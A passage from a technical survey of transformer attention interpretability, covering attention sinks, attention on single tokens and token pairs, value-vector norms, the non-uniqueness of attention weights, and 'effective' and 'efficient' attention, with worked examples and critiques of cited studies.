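Qin and colleagues also tested whether the failing teachers just have poor attention maps. They measured how well a box drawn around the most attended patches in the final layer fits the labelled object in the photograph. DINO-B scored 79.9%, DINOv2-B 69.8%, CLIP-B 68.9% and DeiT-B 51.6%. DeiT's attention locates the object least accurately, yet DeiT is among the best teachers. Similarly, the added components turned a harmful transfer into a helpful one for BEiTv2-B, even though the student's box score fell from 68.2% to 51.6%.

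Most people would accept an attention heat-map that neatly covers the bird in a photograph as a plausible explanation of the label "bird". In these experiments, how well the maps cover the object doesn't predict whether another network can use them. However, the measure of coverage averages over heads, and Li and colleagues found that such averaging removes most of what makes the maps useful. The useful pattern may not be visible in the kind of heat-map people usually look at.

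### Why a successful transfer says little about one weight

The successful transfers are good evidence that a trained transformer's attention maps contain a reusable pattern for combining tokens. This pattern can help another network, with its own features, learn a task better. Random maps do not have the same effect. The clearest cases come from teachers trained without labels.

Unlike the guided MLP, a student transformer is contextual. It uses maps in every layer, so after the first layer the copied weights multiply vectors that already mix information from different tokens. Attention Copy also requires the teacher to process each full test image before the student can classify it. Distillation removes the teacher at test time, but the student then computes its own maps from the whole image. Clark and colleagues' parser is the only receiver here with context-free vectors, and it predicts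 grammar rather than BERT's output.

The accuracy figures also describe hundreds of maps acting together on a large set of images, so they do little to constrain any single weight, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Suppose a layer with two heads needs to average all the patches of an image equally. One head can average the top half and the other the bottom half, with each contributing half of the result. The heads could also split the image into left and right halves. With $n$ patches, the first head gives a patch in the top right corner a weight of $2/n$ if it covers the top half, and 0 if it covers the left half. The layer's output and the patch's share in it are the same in both cases.

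## Attention for single tokens, token pairs and random text

Accuracy figures for hundreds of attention maps give little information about what any one weight depends on. One can work this out exactly for a small enough input, the smallest being a single token.

### A single token

A lone token has a weight of 1 whatever its score, so a head that receives only the vector $x$ outputs $x W^V$, a fixed linear map of $x$. Replacing the query and key matrices with random numbers would not change the output for any word in the vocabulary. "Excellent" and "the" differ only in their value vectors. With a single token, the whole transformer works like an uncontextualised model.

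Researchers feed isolated words to transformers, usually to get one vector per word that they can compare with static word vectors. This works because the vectors still differ between words. A similar comparison of attention weights would not work because the weights would be the same for every word.

The same thing happens at the start of every text in a left-to-right language model such as GPT-2, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head and layer, and the first row of each attention map contains no information. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the first token's hidden vectors are in effect the output of a multi-layer perceptron applied to its embedding. Two texts that begin with "The" therefore have identical vectors at the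 first position in every layer, whatever comes next. The first column of each map, which shows how much later tokens attend to the first one, varies between texts, and its weights are often very large.

Gu and colleagues also found that, from the second layer of LLaMA3-8B onwards, the hidden vector at the first position is far longer than those of the other tokens. A word on its own always occupies this position, so its vector may not be typical of the same word in a sentence. For a related reason, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) uses prompts such as "This is a document about England" instead of bare words.

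### One word between BERT's markers

BERT adds the marker [CLS] before a text and [SEP] after it, so a lone word $w$ has two other positions to attend to. In a first-layer head, its weight on itself is

$$\alpha_{ww} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s(w,\text{CLS}) - s(w,w)} + e^{s(w,\text{SEP}) - s(w,w)}}.$$

The markers have the same embeddings and positions each time, so this number depends only on the word. In later layers, the markers' vectors also carry information from the word, but no other word affects them. Each word therefore has its own context-free attention weights, which in BERT-base form 144 small maps, one per attention head.

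A single word's attention weights are hard to interpret because they compare the word with two markers, [CLS] and [SEP]. Suppose a word has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with [CLS] and 3 with [SEP]. Its weight on itself is 0.11. Another word has the same scores except for a 1 with [SEP], and its weight on itself is 0.42. The second weight is almost four times as large only because the second word matches [SEP], a punctuation-like marker, less strongly, so the weights don't show which word is more important.

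BERT's attention to that marker in ordinary text is also a reason for caution. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long, with a [SEP] after each of two paragraphs. If attention were spread evenly, the two [SEP] tokens would together receive about 1/64 of it. In layers 6 to 10 they received more than half.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its usual function doesn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Another possible explanation is that [SEP] collects information about the paragraph for other tokens to use. Clark and colleagues doubt this, because [SEP] tokens put over 90% of their attention on themselves and each other, and so collect little from the words.

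They also computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for weights on [SEP] were very small. This is good evidence that the vectors at [SEP] add little to the output. Moving attention away from [SEP] could still change the output, because the weights sum to 1 and whatever [SEP] loses must go to other tokens.

If the no-op account is right, a word given to the model alone should put much of its attention on the markers, because a head that relates words to each other has no second word to attend to. A list of such weights for the whole vocabulary would then mostly reflect the absence of other words in the input.

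### Random tokens and repeated tokens

BERT's [SEP] token is an attention sink, a position that receives much attention whatever its content. In left-to-right models, the sink is usually the first token. Gu and colleagues tested whether the sink still appears without meaningful text by giving four models random tokens, or one random token repeated throughout.

They count a head as having a sink if the first token's attention weight, averaged over all the tokens that can attend to it, is above 0.3. With 64 tokens, equal attention would give an average of about 0.07. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink.

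| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

Most sinks remain when the text is meaningless, so in these models a large part of the typical attention map has little to do with the text's meaning. But Mistral loses almost a quarter of its sinks, so the content has some effect. The measure covers only the weight on the first token, so how the heads divide the remaining weight could still depend on which random words are present.

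The zeros in the last column follow from the way these models represent position. LLaMA and Mistral use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and leaves the embeddings and value vectors alone. If every token is the same, every value vector in the first layer is the same vector $v$, and the output at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti}\, v_i = v \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti} = v.$$

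All positions have identical vectors after the first layer and, by the same argument, after every later layer, so the model processes the repeated token exactly as it would a single one. The attention weights can still vary between positions, because the rotation changes the scores, but they do not affect the output. Each copy also has the unusually long vector that normally marks the first token, so the first position no longer stands out.

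For a model without any position encoding, the weight on each of $t$ repeated tokens is exactly $1/t$. For rotary encoding, Gu and colleagues prove an upper limit:

$$\alpha_{ti} \le \frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi} + t - 1},$$

where $\xi$ is the largest score that a query and key of their lengths could produce. The limit falls to 0 as the text gets longer, but it can be weak for short texts. With 64 tokens it is 0.10 for $\xi = 1$ and 0.997 for $\xi = 5$. The measured result is therefore stronger than the proof, since the sinks had vanished completely at 64 tokens.

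GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so repeated tokens still differ and the sink remains. Gu and colleagues traced the sink to the first position vector. When they swapped that vector with the fifth in the repeated-token test, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 62.3% to 1.4%, and 57.6% of heads had a sink on the fifth. In this model the large weight depends on the position vector much more than on the word there.

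### Why sinks form

Gu and colleagues also trained small LLaMA-style models, with about 60 million non-embedding parameters, to find out what produces a sink. In the standard version, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. Replacing the first token of each training text with a random token raised the share to 27%, so the sink doesn't depend on that token being informative. When the same token was always in the second or third position, the sink moved to that position and appeared in about 69% of heads.

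In another version, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero, so attention to this key added nothing to the head's output. Still, 73% of heads developed a sink on it, none kept one on the first token, and the model predicted text about as well as before. They conclude that a sink stores surplus attention. The surplus arises because softmax weights must sum to 1, even when no token is relevant to the query.

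Sinks nearly disappeared when the weights no longer had to sum to 1. With a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, only 0.4% of heads had a sink. When Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their total, so that they again summed to 1, the share rose to 30%. In larger, billion-parameter models, switching from softmax to independent sigmoid weights lowered the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5%, but made predictions slightly worse (a loss of 3.10 against 3.07).

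In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a head can be idle for a given token. In a hard switch, the head outputs zero. In a soft switch, the token receives nothing from other tokens, but the head may still transform the token's own vector. A token can achieve the soft switch by putting all its weight on itself, which they call diagonal attention. The head then acts as it does on a one-token text, applying a fixed map to a single vector with a weight of 1.

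Súkeník and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions which they check in pretrained models, a head is a hard switch if and only if it is a sink. A sink is a hard switch because putting all the weight on a position with a value vector of zero gives an output of zero. The converse is less obvious, because a head could in principle also output zero by spreading its attention over words whose value vectors cancel out, but the cancellation would have to work for every text, and the words differ from text to text. They also show that, in a wide range of settings, a sink requires smaller parameters than diagonal attention, which would help explain why sinks are more common in trained models.

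*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax transformers need sinks for trigger-conditional tasks, in which a model should respond only if a certain token appears. Such proofs depend on their assumptions about the data. Súkeník and colleagues describe a contemporaneous proof that assumes that any pair of tokens found together anywhere in a text sometimes occurs at exactly positions 2 and 3, and say their own result doesn't need this assumption.

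Researchers disagree about whether sinks are idle. Súkeník and colleagues survey earlier proposals that the sink adds a shared tag to later tokens, which subsequent layers can use, and that some counting tasks need it. Another proposal is that sinks prevent oversmoothing, where repeated averaging makes the vectors of all tokens alike. Súkeník and colleagues tested part of this idea by making attention more uniform in trained models. The tokens became more similar in most heads, but the researchers also show that the other matrices in a layer could in principle counteract the effect.

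These accounts differ on what a sink does for the network, but none treats its weight as a measure of the relevance of the word there. A large weight on a sink is more informative about the query token than about the sink. In Clark and colleagues' direct-object head, for example, it indicates that the current word is probably not an object.

Leaving the sink out of a heat-map can instead make a nearly idle head look active. Suppose "watched" puts 0.90 of its attention on the first token, 0.08 on "film" and 0.02 on everything else. Dropping the first token and rescaling the rest raises the weight on "film" to 0.80. Clark and colleagues ignored the markers when they looked for each word's most attended other word. That is reasonable for finding a grammatical parent, which requires only a ranking, but a ranking doesn't show whether the head was nearly idle.

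### Inserted slots without content

Natural sinks contain real tokens, so some of the attention they get might be due to their content. One can test this by adding positions and varying their content. Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Gate Always Closes*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After the image, they inserted four vectors meant to describe how the objects in it relate to each other. They multiplied these vectors by a learned number called a gate, so training could make them larger or smaller.

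In a design without a gate, the four slots received 13.5% of the attention from the answer, averaged over all 32 layers. That is about 20 times the 0.65% they would have received if attention were spread equally. When Farazi and colleagues replaced the vectors with zeros, the slots still received 13 times the equal share, so high attention alone doesn't show that the model relied heavily on the inserted information.

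In most of the designs with a gate, the attention was even higher and was less related to the content. The table shows two of these designs and their accuracy on 1,000 questions about relations between objects. Farazi and colleagues rescaled the inserted vectors to the typical length of a word vector in the first design but not in the second.

| Inserted vectors | Setting | Attention, as a multiple of chance | Accuracy (%) |
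|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | zeros | 37.5 | 49.9 |
| Rescaled | learned gate | 39.9 | 50.2 |
| Rescaled | fully on | 2.2 | 53.3 |
| Not rescaled | zeros | 35.5 | 50.7 |
| Not rescaled | learned gate | 36.7 | 44.0 |
| Not rescaled | fully on | 11.1 | 12.2 |

Both designs draw nearly 40 times the chance level of attention at the learned gate. The content makes almost no difference to accuracy in the first design and lowers it by 6.7 percentage points in the second. When the unscaled vectors are fully on, they ruin the model's answers but get less than a third of the attention that empty slots get. The attention figures therefore don't show which of these vectors influenced the output. Farazi and colleagues recommend testing for influence by removing the content and measuring what changes.

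Their control is limited because the vectors are zero only when they enter the first layer. A zero vector has a zero query, so all its scores are 0 and it attends equally to every token it can reach. From then on, the slot contains an average of information from the image and text before it, which later tokens may be using when they attend to the slot. The slots were also present during fine-tuning, so the model could have adapted to them. Removing them raised accuracy from 49.9% to 53.2% in the first design and from 50.7% to 54.3% in the second, which means that even empty slots affect the answers. The experiment separates attention from the inserted content, but it doesn't show that attention to the slots has no effect.

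### Scores for bare token pairs

With one token the weight is constant, and with random text it often goes to a sink. The attention score is a better candidate for something that belongs to the words themselves. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat a head as two separate matrices. The first, $W_{QK} = W^Q (W^K)^\top$, determines where the head attends, and the second, $W_{VO}$, determines what it adds to the output once it attends there. With all the static word vectors stacked into a matrix $E$, the scores for every pair of tokens are

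$$S = \frac{E\, W_{QK}\, E^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Row $a$ of $S$ contains the scores of token $a$ as the query with every possible key. The table is not symmetric, so "film" can match "watched" strongly as a query and weakly as a key. A head in the original transformer reduces each token to 64 numbers as a query and another 64 as a key, so its 1.4 billion pair scores come from fewer than 5 million numbers and can't all vary independently.

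These scores are the same wherever the two words occur, but the weights also depend on the other tokens' scores. The table shows the weight that a score of 2 produces as those other scores vary.

| Competing tokens | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| one, with a score of 0 | $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$ | 0.88 |
| nine, each with a score of 0 | $e^2/(e^2 + 9)$ | 0.45 |
| one, with a score of 4 | $e^2/(e^2 + e^4)$ | 0.12 |

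A heat map would show the pair as dominant in the first case and minor in the third, even though both words and the head's parameters are the same.

Something does carry over from one text to another. If the query $a$ can attend to both $b$ and $c$, then

$$\frac{\alpha_{ab}}{\alpha_{ac}} = e^{s(a,b) - s(a,c)},$$

and the other tokens cancel out. In the first two rows of the table, the token with a score of 2 gets 7.39 times the weight of each competitor, even though its own weight falls by almost half. The classifier without an encoder that Serrano and Smith trained has the same property, except that its query never changes.

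The ratio also shows that a single score means little. Adding 10 to every score in a row of $S$ would leave all the weights unchanged. A score of 2 can be called high only relative to the scores of other keys for the same query, for instance their average over the vocabulary.

### Position, normalisation and later layers

Real models complicate this picture, even in the first layer. GPT-2 and the original transformer add a position vector $p$ to each embedding, so the product of query and key has four parts:

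$$(e_a + p_i)\, W_{QK}\, (e_b + p_j)^\top = e_a W_{QK} e_b^\top + e_a W_{QK} p_j^\top + p_i W_{QK} e_b^\top + p_i W_{QK} p_j^\top.$$

Only the first part is the score for the token pair alone. The other parts can matter a lot, since Gu and colleagues moved GPT-2's attention sink just by swapping two position vectors.

With rotary encoding, a pair's score depends on the distance between its tokens. The encoding splits the query and key into two-dimensional parts and rotates each part at its own speed, the fastest by one radian per token. Suppose a query and key have only this fastest part, point in the same direction before rotation, and have a score of 2 when they are at the same position. The score is $2\cos(1) \approx 1.08$ at a distance of one token and $2\cos(3) \approx -1.98$ at a distance of three, so the same two tokens go from a strong match to a strong mismatch. A real head adds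 up many parts, most of which rotate much more slowly, so its scores usually change less abruptly. Still, a table of pair scores for such a model is incomplete without the distance.

Many models also normalise each vector before they compute queries and keys. The LLaMA models divide it by the root mean square of its components and multiply each component by a learned factor. One can compute this exactly for a static word vector, so a first-layer score that includes the normalisation and the distance is still correct. GPT-2 adds the position vector to the word vector before normalising, which changes the length of the sum, so the four parts above separate less cleanly.

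From the second layer on, each input combines the word's static vector with what earlier layers added, and normalisation shrinks the word's share when those additions are large. Multiplying $E$ by a later layer's matrices therefore gives the scores a head would produce for inputs it never receives. Some researchers first pass the static vectors through the first layer's feed-forward part, which brings them closer to what later heads receive but still leaves out information from other tokens.

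A newer approach keeps the idea of a pair score and replaces the tokens with learned features. A separate network breaks each hidden vector down into a sum of a few recurring directions. Each direction is a feature, which might stand for something like "plural noun" or "name of a city". If the query's vector is $\sum_k f_k u_k$ plus a remainder, and the key's is $\sum_l g_l u_l$ plus a remainder, the score becomes

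$$s = \sum_{k,l} f_k\, g_l\, \frac{u_k W_{QK} u_l^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \text{terms that involve the remainders}.$$

The fraction is a coefficient that is fixed in the head for each pair of features, while the activations $f_k$ and $g_l$ come from the text. If the coefficient is 0.5 and the activations are 2 and 3, the pair contributes 3 to the score. Pair scores can therefore be used in later layers, where a word alone describes the input poorly. The activations still depend on context, and the remainders can be large. Rotary encoding again makes the coefficient vary with distance. The sum also accounts only for the score, while the attention weight depends on the softmax and the competing tokens as well.

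### Inferring what a head does from its parameters

The other matrix, $W_{VO}$, can also be studied without any text. Elhelo and Geva did this for six language models with a method they call MAPS. Instead of asking which tokens a head attends to, they ask which tokens it makes more likely if it does attend to a given token. With $U$ for the matrix that turns the model's final vectors into scores for the next token, they compute

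$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U.$$

Row $s$ of $M$ ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the head promotes each token when it attends to $s$. If the row for "France" has "Paris" near the top, the row for "Egypt" has "Cairo", and so on, the head probably maps countries to capitals. Elhelo and Geva collected word pairs for 20 such relations. They count a head as implementing a relation if the right answer is among the highest-ranked tokens (the top 10 in most cases) for at least 15% of the pairs.

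To check the method, they ran the models on short prompts and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the position of the word. They did this both with normal attention and with the head's attention restricted to the word itself, which sets the weight to 1, as in the one-token case. The table gives the correlation across heads in Llama-3.1 8B between the measurements from parameters and those from prompts.

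| Relation | Attention restricted to the word | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Adjective to superlative | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Finding a word's first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Finding a word's last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Company to product | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The correlations are mostly high, partly because both measurements use the same $W_{VO}$ and $U$. They differ only in whether the input is a static word vector or the hidden vector from a real prompt, so the left-hand column mainly shows that the hidden vector still resembles the word enough for the head to treat it the same way. For some relations, such as finding a word's last letter, the correlation is much lower when the head can attend to the rest of the prompt.

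Removing heads provides stronger evidence. Elhelo and Geva switched off up to 150 heads in Pythia 12B, starting with those that MAPS ranked highest for a relation. Without the country-to-capital heads, accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 97% to 0%, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on other tasks stayed at about 90%. The effect was less specific for comparatives such as "bigger", where accuracy fell from 91% to 20% but accuracy on control tasks also fell, from 92% to 63%. In the Llama-3.1 models the losses were often smaller, though for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than both the losses from removing random heads and the losses on control tasks.

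A head's effect on a word can thus be quite stable across contexts, even when its attention weight on that word varies. The same weight on "France" leads to "Paris" in one head and to a copy of "France" in another. MAPS doesn't predict when either head will attend to "France", since it leaves out the query and key matrices. Elhelo and Geva list this as a limitation, and also note that the method only covers operations that can be expressed as pairs of single tokens.

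They also found fewer recognisable functions in early layers. When they had GPT-4o describe the strongest mappings of each head in two of the models, it found a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Bare pair scores, by contrast, are most accurate in the first layer and become less reliable in higher layers. For most heads, the parameters and static word vectors therefore reveal either where the head attends or what it does there, but seldom both.

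## Why an attention weight alone does not fix a token's contribution

An attention weight does not show what a head does with the vectors it attends to. These vectors differ in length, so a token with a large weight can still contribute little to the output. Different weights could also have produced the same output. From the second layer on, each vector mixes information from several tokens, so its weight cannot be attributed to a single token.

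### Value vectors of different lengths

The output of a head is a sum with one term for each attended token. If $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, the head's output for token $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O.$$

The function $f$ computes the value vector, including a learned constant $b^V$, and multiplies it by the head's output matrix $W^O$. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring a token's contribution by the length of its whole term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of by the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone.

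A weight of 0.9 on a transformed vector $f(x)$ of length 0.1 gives a contribution of 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 gives 0.5. A heat-map would show the first token nine times as strongly as the second, although the second contributes more than five times as much. When there is only one token, its weight is always 1, so any difference between words has to come from $f(x)$.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the lengths of the transformed vectors vary in BERT-base, using the same Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

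The rank correlation between attention weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. So when BERT puts a large weight on a marker, the transformed vector is usually short, which largely offsets the weight. By this measure, [SEP] contributes little even in the middle layers, which supports Clark and colleagues' no-op account.

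Kobayashi and colleagues also compared attention weights and transformed vector lengths with how often each word occurs in BERT's training text. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but the weights hardly correlated with frequency (0.06). Excluding the markers, periods and commas changed the correlations to 0.69 and 0.28, respectively. A word's frequency in the training text is the same whatever sentence it appears in, so here the transformed length is more closely related to a fixed property of the word than the attention weight is.

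The measure also improves the word alignments extracted from a translation model. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English transformers and paired each English word with the German word that had either the highest weight or the largest contribution. They compared the pairs with human alignments using alignment error rate, where lower is better. For the English word the decoder has just read, the rate in the best layer fell from 29.8 with weights to 25.0 with contributions, averaged over five training runs. For the word it is about to write, the best rates were 47.7 and 41.4. A standard statistical aligner scored 28.4. Much of the improvement comes from the end-of-sentence marker, which attracts large weights but has short transformed vectors. Agreement with human alignments is evidence of plausibility, but not of faithfulness.

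The length of a token's weighted vector is also an incomplete measure of its contribution, because it ignores direction. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and their transformed vectors are $v$ and $-v$, both of length 5, each contributes 2.5 by this measure, but the head's output is zero. The layer also adds the head's output to the vector of the token being updated, so a contribution that is large within the head may be small within the layer.

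### Different weights with the same output

Suppose value vectors have only one component, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give an output of 1, and so do the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5). The middle token has half the weight in the first case and none in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

Brunner and colleagues proved that this can happen in any transformer if the text is long enough. Let $V$ be the matrix of value vectors, with $n$ rows for the tokens and $d_v$ columns, and let $a$ be one token's row of attention weights. Adding a row $\tilde a$ to the weights leaves the output unchanged if

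$$(a + \tilde a)V = aV, \qquad \text{that is, if } \tilde a V = 0.$$

This is a system of $d_v$ equations in $n$ unknowns, so it has at least $n - d_v$ independent solutions when $n$ is larger than $d_v$. The new weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of $\tilde a$ must sum to 0. This adds one equation and leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent solutions.

The new weights can't be negative either. The softmax makes every original weight strictly positive, so one can always shrink $\tilde a$ by a factor $\lambda$ until no weight falls below zero:

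$$\lambda \le \min_{i:\, \tilde a_i < 0} \frac{a_i}{|\tilde a_i|}.$$

In the example, $\tilde a = (1, -2, 1)$ and $\lambda$ can be at most 0.25, the value that gives the second set of weights. If the original weights are very uneven, some are close to zero, which may limit $\lambda$ to small values.

In BERT-base, each attention head's value vectors have 64 components, so in any text of at least 66 tokens, a row of attention weights can always be changed without changing the head's output. Each row can be changed in at least 63 independent ways in a text of 128 tokens, and in at least 447 in a text of 512.

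Texts of up to 64 tokens usually have linearly independent value vectors, so the only change $\tilde a$ to the attention weights that leaves the output the same is $\tilde a = 0$. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, checked this in a one-layer transformer encoder trained on IMDB reviews. The number of independent value vectors rose with the length of the text up to 64 tokens, then stayed at 64.

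Some short texts are exceptions. In the first layer of a model with rotary encoding, a repeated word has the same value vector in both places, so the head's output doesn't depend on how it divides the weight between them. Value vectors can also be nearly linearly dependent, so that different weights give almost the same output. Even when each set of weights gives a different head output, many of those outputs may lead to the same predicted class.

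Bhardwaj and colleagues object that the proof does not account for how a head produces its weights. The logarithm of an attention weight equals its score, up to a constant for the row, so every alternative map corresponds to a table of scores. A head computes these scores by multiplying queries and keys, and if these have $d_k$ components, the table has rank at most $d_k$. For 128 tokens, an arbitrary table can have rank 128, but the table from a BERT-base head has rank at most 64. There are therefore many alternative maps that the head cannot produce.

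Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns gives an idea of why the size of the keys matters. Suppose a text's keys and value vectors stay fixed and only one query changes. In BERT-base, the query and the weighted average of the value vectors each have 64 components, so matching a given average means solving 64 equations in 64 unknowns. Usually, no other query close to the original will give the same average. If the keys, and therefore the query, had fewer components, there would be more equations than unknowns, and such alternatives would be even rarer.

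Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof implies, but still not always unique. They propose two remedies. One is to use smaller keys. The other is to give each head value vectors as long as the token embeddings and to add the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. They report that greater identifiability did not reduce performance on ten text classification datasets.

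Non-uniqueness matters for explanation because two heat-maps of the same text can look quite different while the prediction stays the same. One can still read the weights directly from the model.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues use the same algebra to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. They split each row of weights into a component that $V$ maps to zero and a component at right angles to it, and they call the second component effective attention. In the example with the values 0, 1 and 2, both sets of weights have the effective attention (0, 0.2, 0.4). Effective weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1.

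On texts of up to 64 tokens, effective and raw attention are identical if the value vectors are independent. On longer Wikipedia passages, Brunner and colleagues found that the correlation between the two fell as the number of tokens rose. Effective attention lacked raw attention's peak for [SEP] in BERT's middle layers and its sharp peak for punctuation in the last few layers. In one head they examined, on a passage about the children of military families, most of the raw attention went to the markers and to positions near the token itself, while effective attention showed a link to the word "them" 48 positions away. They warn against reading too much into this single example.

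Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute effective attention with a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that $V$ maps to zero. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five tasks and used an existing image classifier to sort 1,000 attention maps by visual pattern. In a vertical pattern, most tokens attend to the same position, typically a marker. In a block pattern, tokens attend within their own sentence. The table shows the estimated percentage of maps with each pattern.

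| Task | Vertical, raw | Vertical, effective | Block, raw | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

Sun and Marasović take the increase in block patterns as a sign that effective attention is better for finding the linguistic features a task needs. But the size of the change is hard to reconcile with the theory. The MRPC examples that Brunner and colleagues used average only 58 tokens, so the two kinds of map should be identical for many of them, yet vertical patterns fell by more than half. Padding might explain this. If Sun and Marasović padded every text to 128 tokens, the extra rows in $V$ would create directions that have no effect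 and that the text alone would not produce. Part of the difference would then come from the padding rather than from how BERT treats the words.

Sun and Marasović also looked at what [CLS] attends to in the last layer. Under effective attention, [SEP] lost its dominance in every task except SST-2, while the weight on [CLS] stayed about the same. Kobayashi and colleagues found that [CLS] contributes little, but the two results are compatible. Effective attention removes weight only where value vectors depend on each other, so a very short vector that points in its own direction keeps its full weight. Kobayashi and colleagues also used BERT without fine-tuning, whereas Sun and Marasović fine-tuned it on tasks in which it makes its prediction from [CLS].

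### Efficient attention and its negative weights

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reply that non-uniqueness does not rule out attention as an explanation. They object to effective attention because it isn't a probability distribution, and propose "efficient attention" instead. To compute it, one adds a column of ones to $V$ and removes only what this larger matrix maps to zero:

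$$a_{\text{eff}} = a - \mathrm{proj}_{N}\, a, \qquad N = \{\tilde a : \tilde a\,[V, \mathbf{1}] = 0\}.$$

Because of the column of ones, the removed part sums to 0 and the remaining weights still sum to 1. Removing this part doesn't change the output, and for given value vectors, all weights that produce the same output have the same efficient attention.

Naim and Asher also claim that the result is always a probability distribution, which would mean that no weight is ever negative. A three-token counterexample, which is not from the paper, contradicts this. Let the values be 1, −1 and 0, and the attention weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The only direction without an effect is $(1, 1, -2)$, since its entries sum to 0 and $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) + (-2) \times 0 = 0$. Projecting the weights onto it gives a coefficient of $0.97/6 \approx 0.162$, so

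$$a_{\text{eff}} \approx (0.98,\ 0.01,\ 0.01) - 0.162 \times (1,\ 1,\ -2) \approx (0.82,\ -0.15,\ 0.33).$$

These weights sum to 1 and give the correct output of 0.97, but one of them is negative. The third token's weight has risen from 0.01 to 0.33, even though its value is 0 and it can't contribute anything. Brunner and colleagues had already mentioned a variant with this constraint and thought its interpretation was unclear. The HAL archive lists only one version of Naim and Asher's paper, from December 2024.

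One can repair the definition by choosing the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares from all non-negative weights that sum to 1 and give the same output. There is always exactly one such set. In the example it is (0.97, 0, 0.03), very close to the original weights. The first token's weight can only vary between 0.97 and 0.985 without changing the output or making another weight negative, so any valid alternative would produce nearly the same heat-map.

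Naim and Asher's experiments use Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers, which have one attention layer, rather than transformers. On four datasets, replacing the raw weights with efficient ones changed the predictions by 0.02 to 0.03 (root mean square). The change would be zero in exact arithmetic. Naim and Asher attribute it to calculation errors, but rounding errors are normally much smaller than this, so their procedure may also have altered the weights in some other way.

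They also compared the base models with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries and report that the two have almost the same efficient attention when their predictions agree. If so, the heat-maps would differ only in the part that has no effect. But the theory doesn't predict this result, because it compares different weights on the same vectors, and the adversary is a separately trained LSTM with its own vectors. The distances between efficient weights in the paper's appendix are also not negligible, ranging from 0.15 on news to 0.70 on the baseball and hockey posts.

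In a third experiment, Naim and Asher replaced each weight $\alpha$ with $1 - \alpha$ and found that the efficient attention and the predictions changed. This is a weak test of whether attention explains predictions. For a text of $n$ tokens, the new weights sum to $n - 1$, so unless they rescaled these weights, the classifier received summary vectors much larger than any in training.

### What the hidden vectors contain

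Even with the right value vectors and unique weights, one would know only what each position contributes, which can differ from what its original token contributes. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of the vector at each position comes from that position's own token, and found that this share shrinks with depth. The token was always the largest single contributor in the first three layers, but by the sixth layer another token contributed more in 18% of cases.

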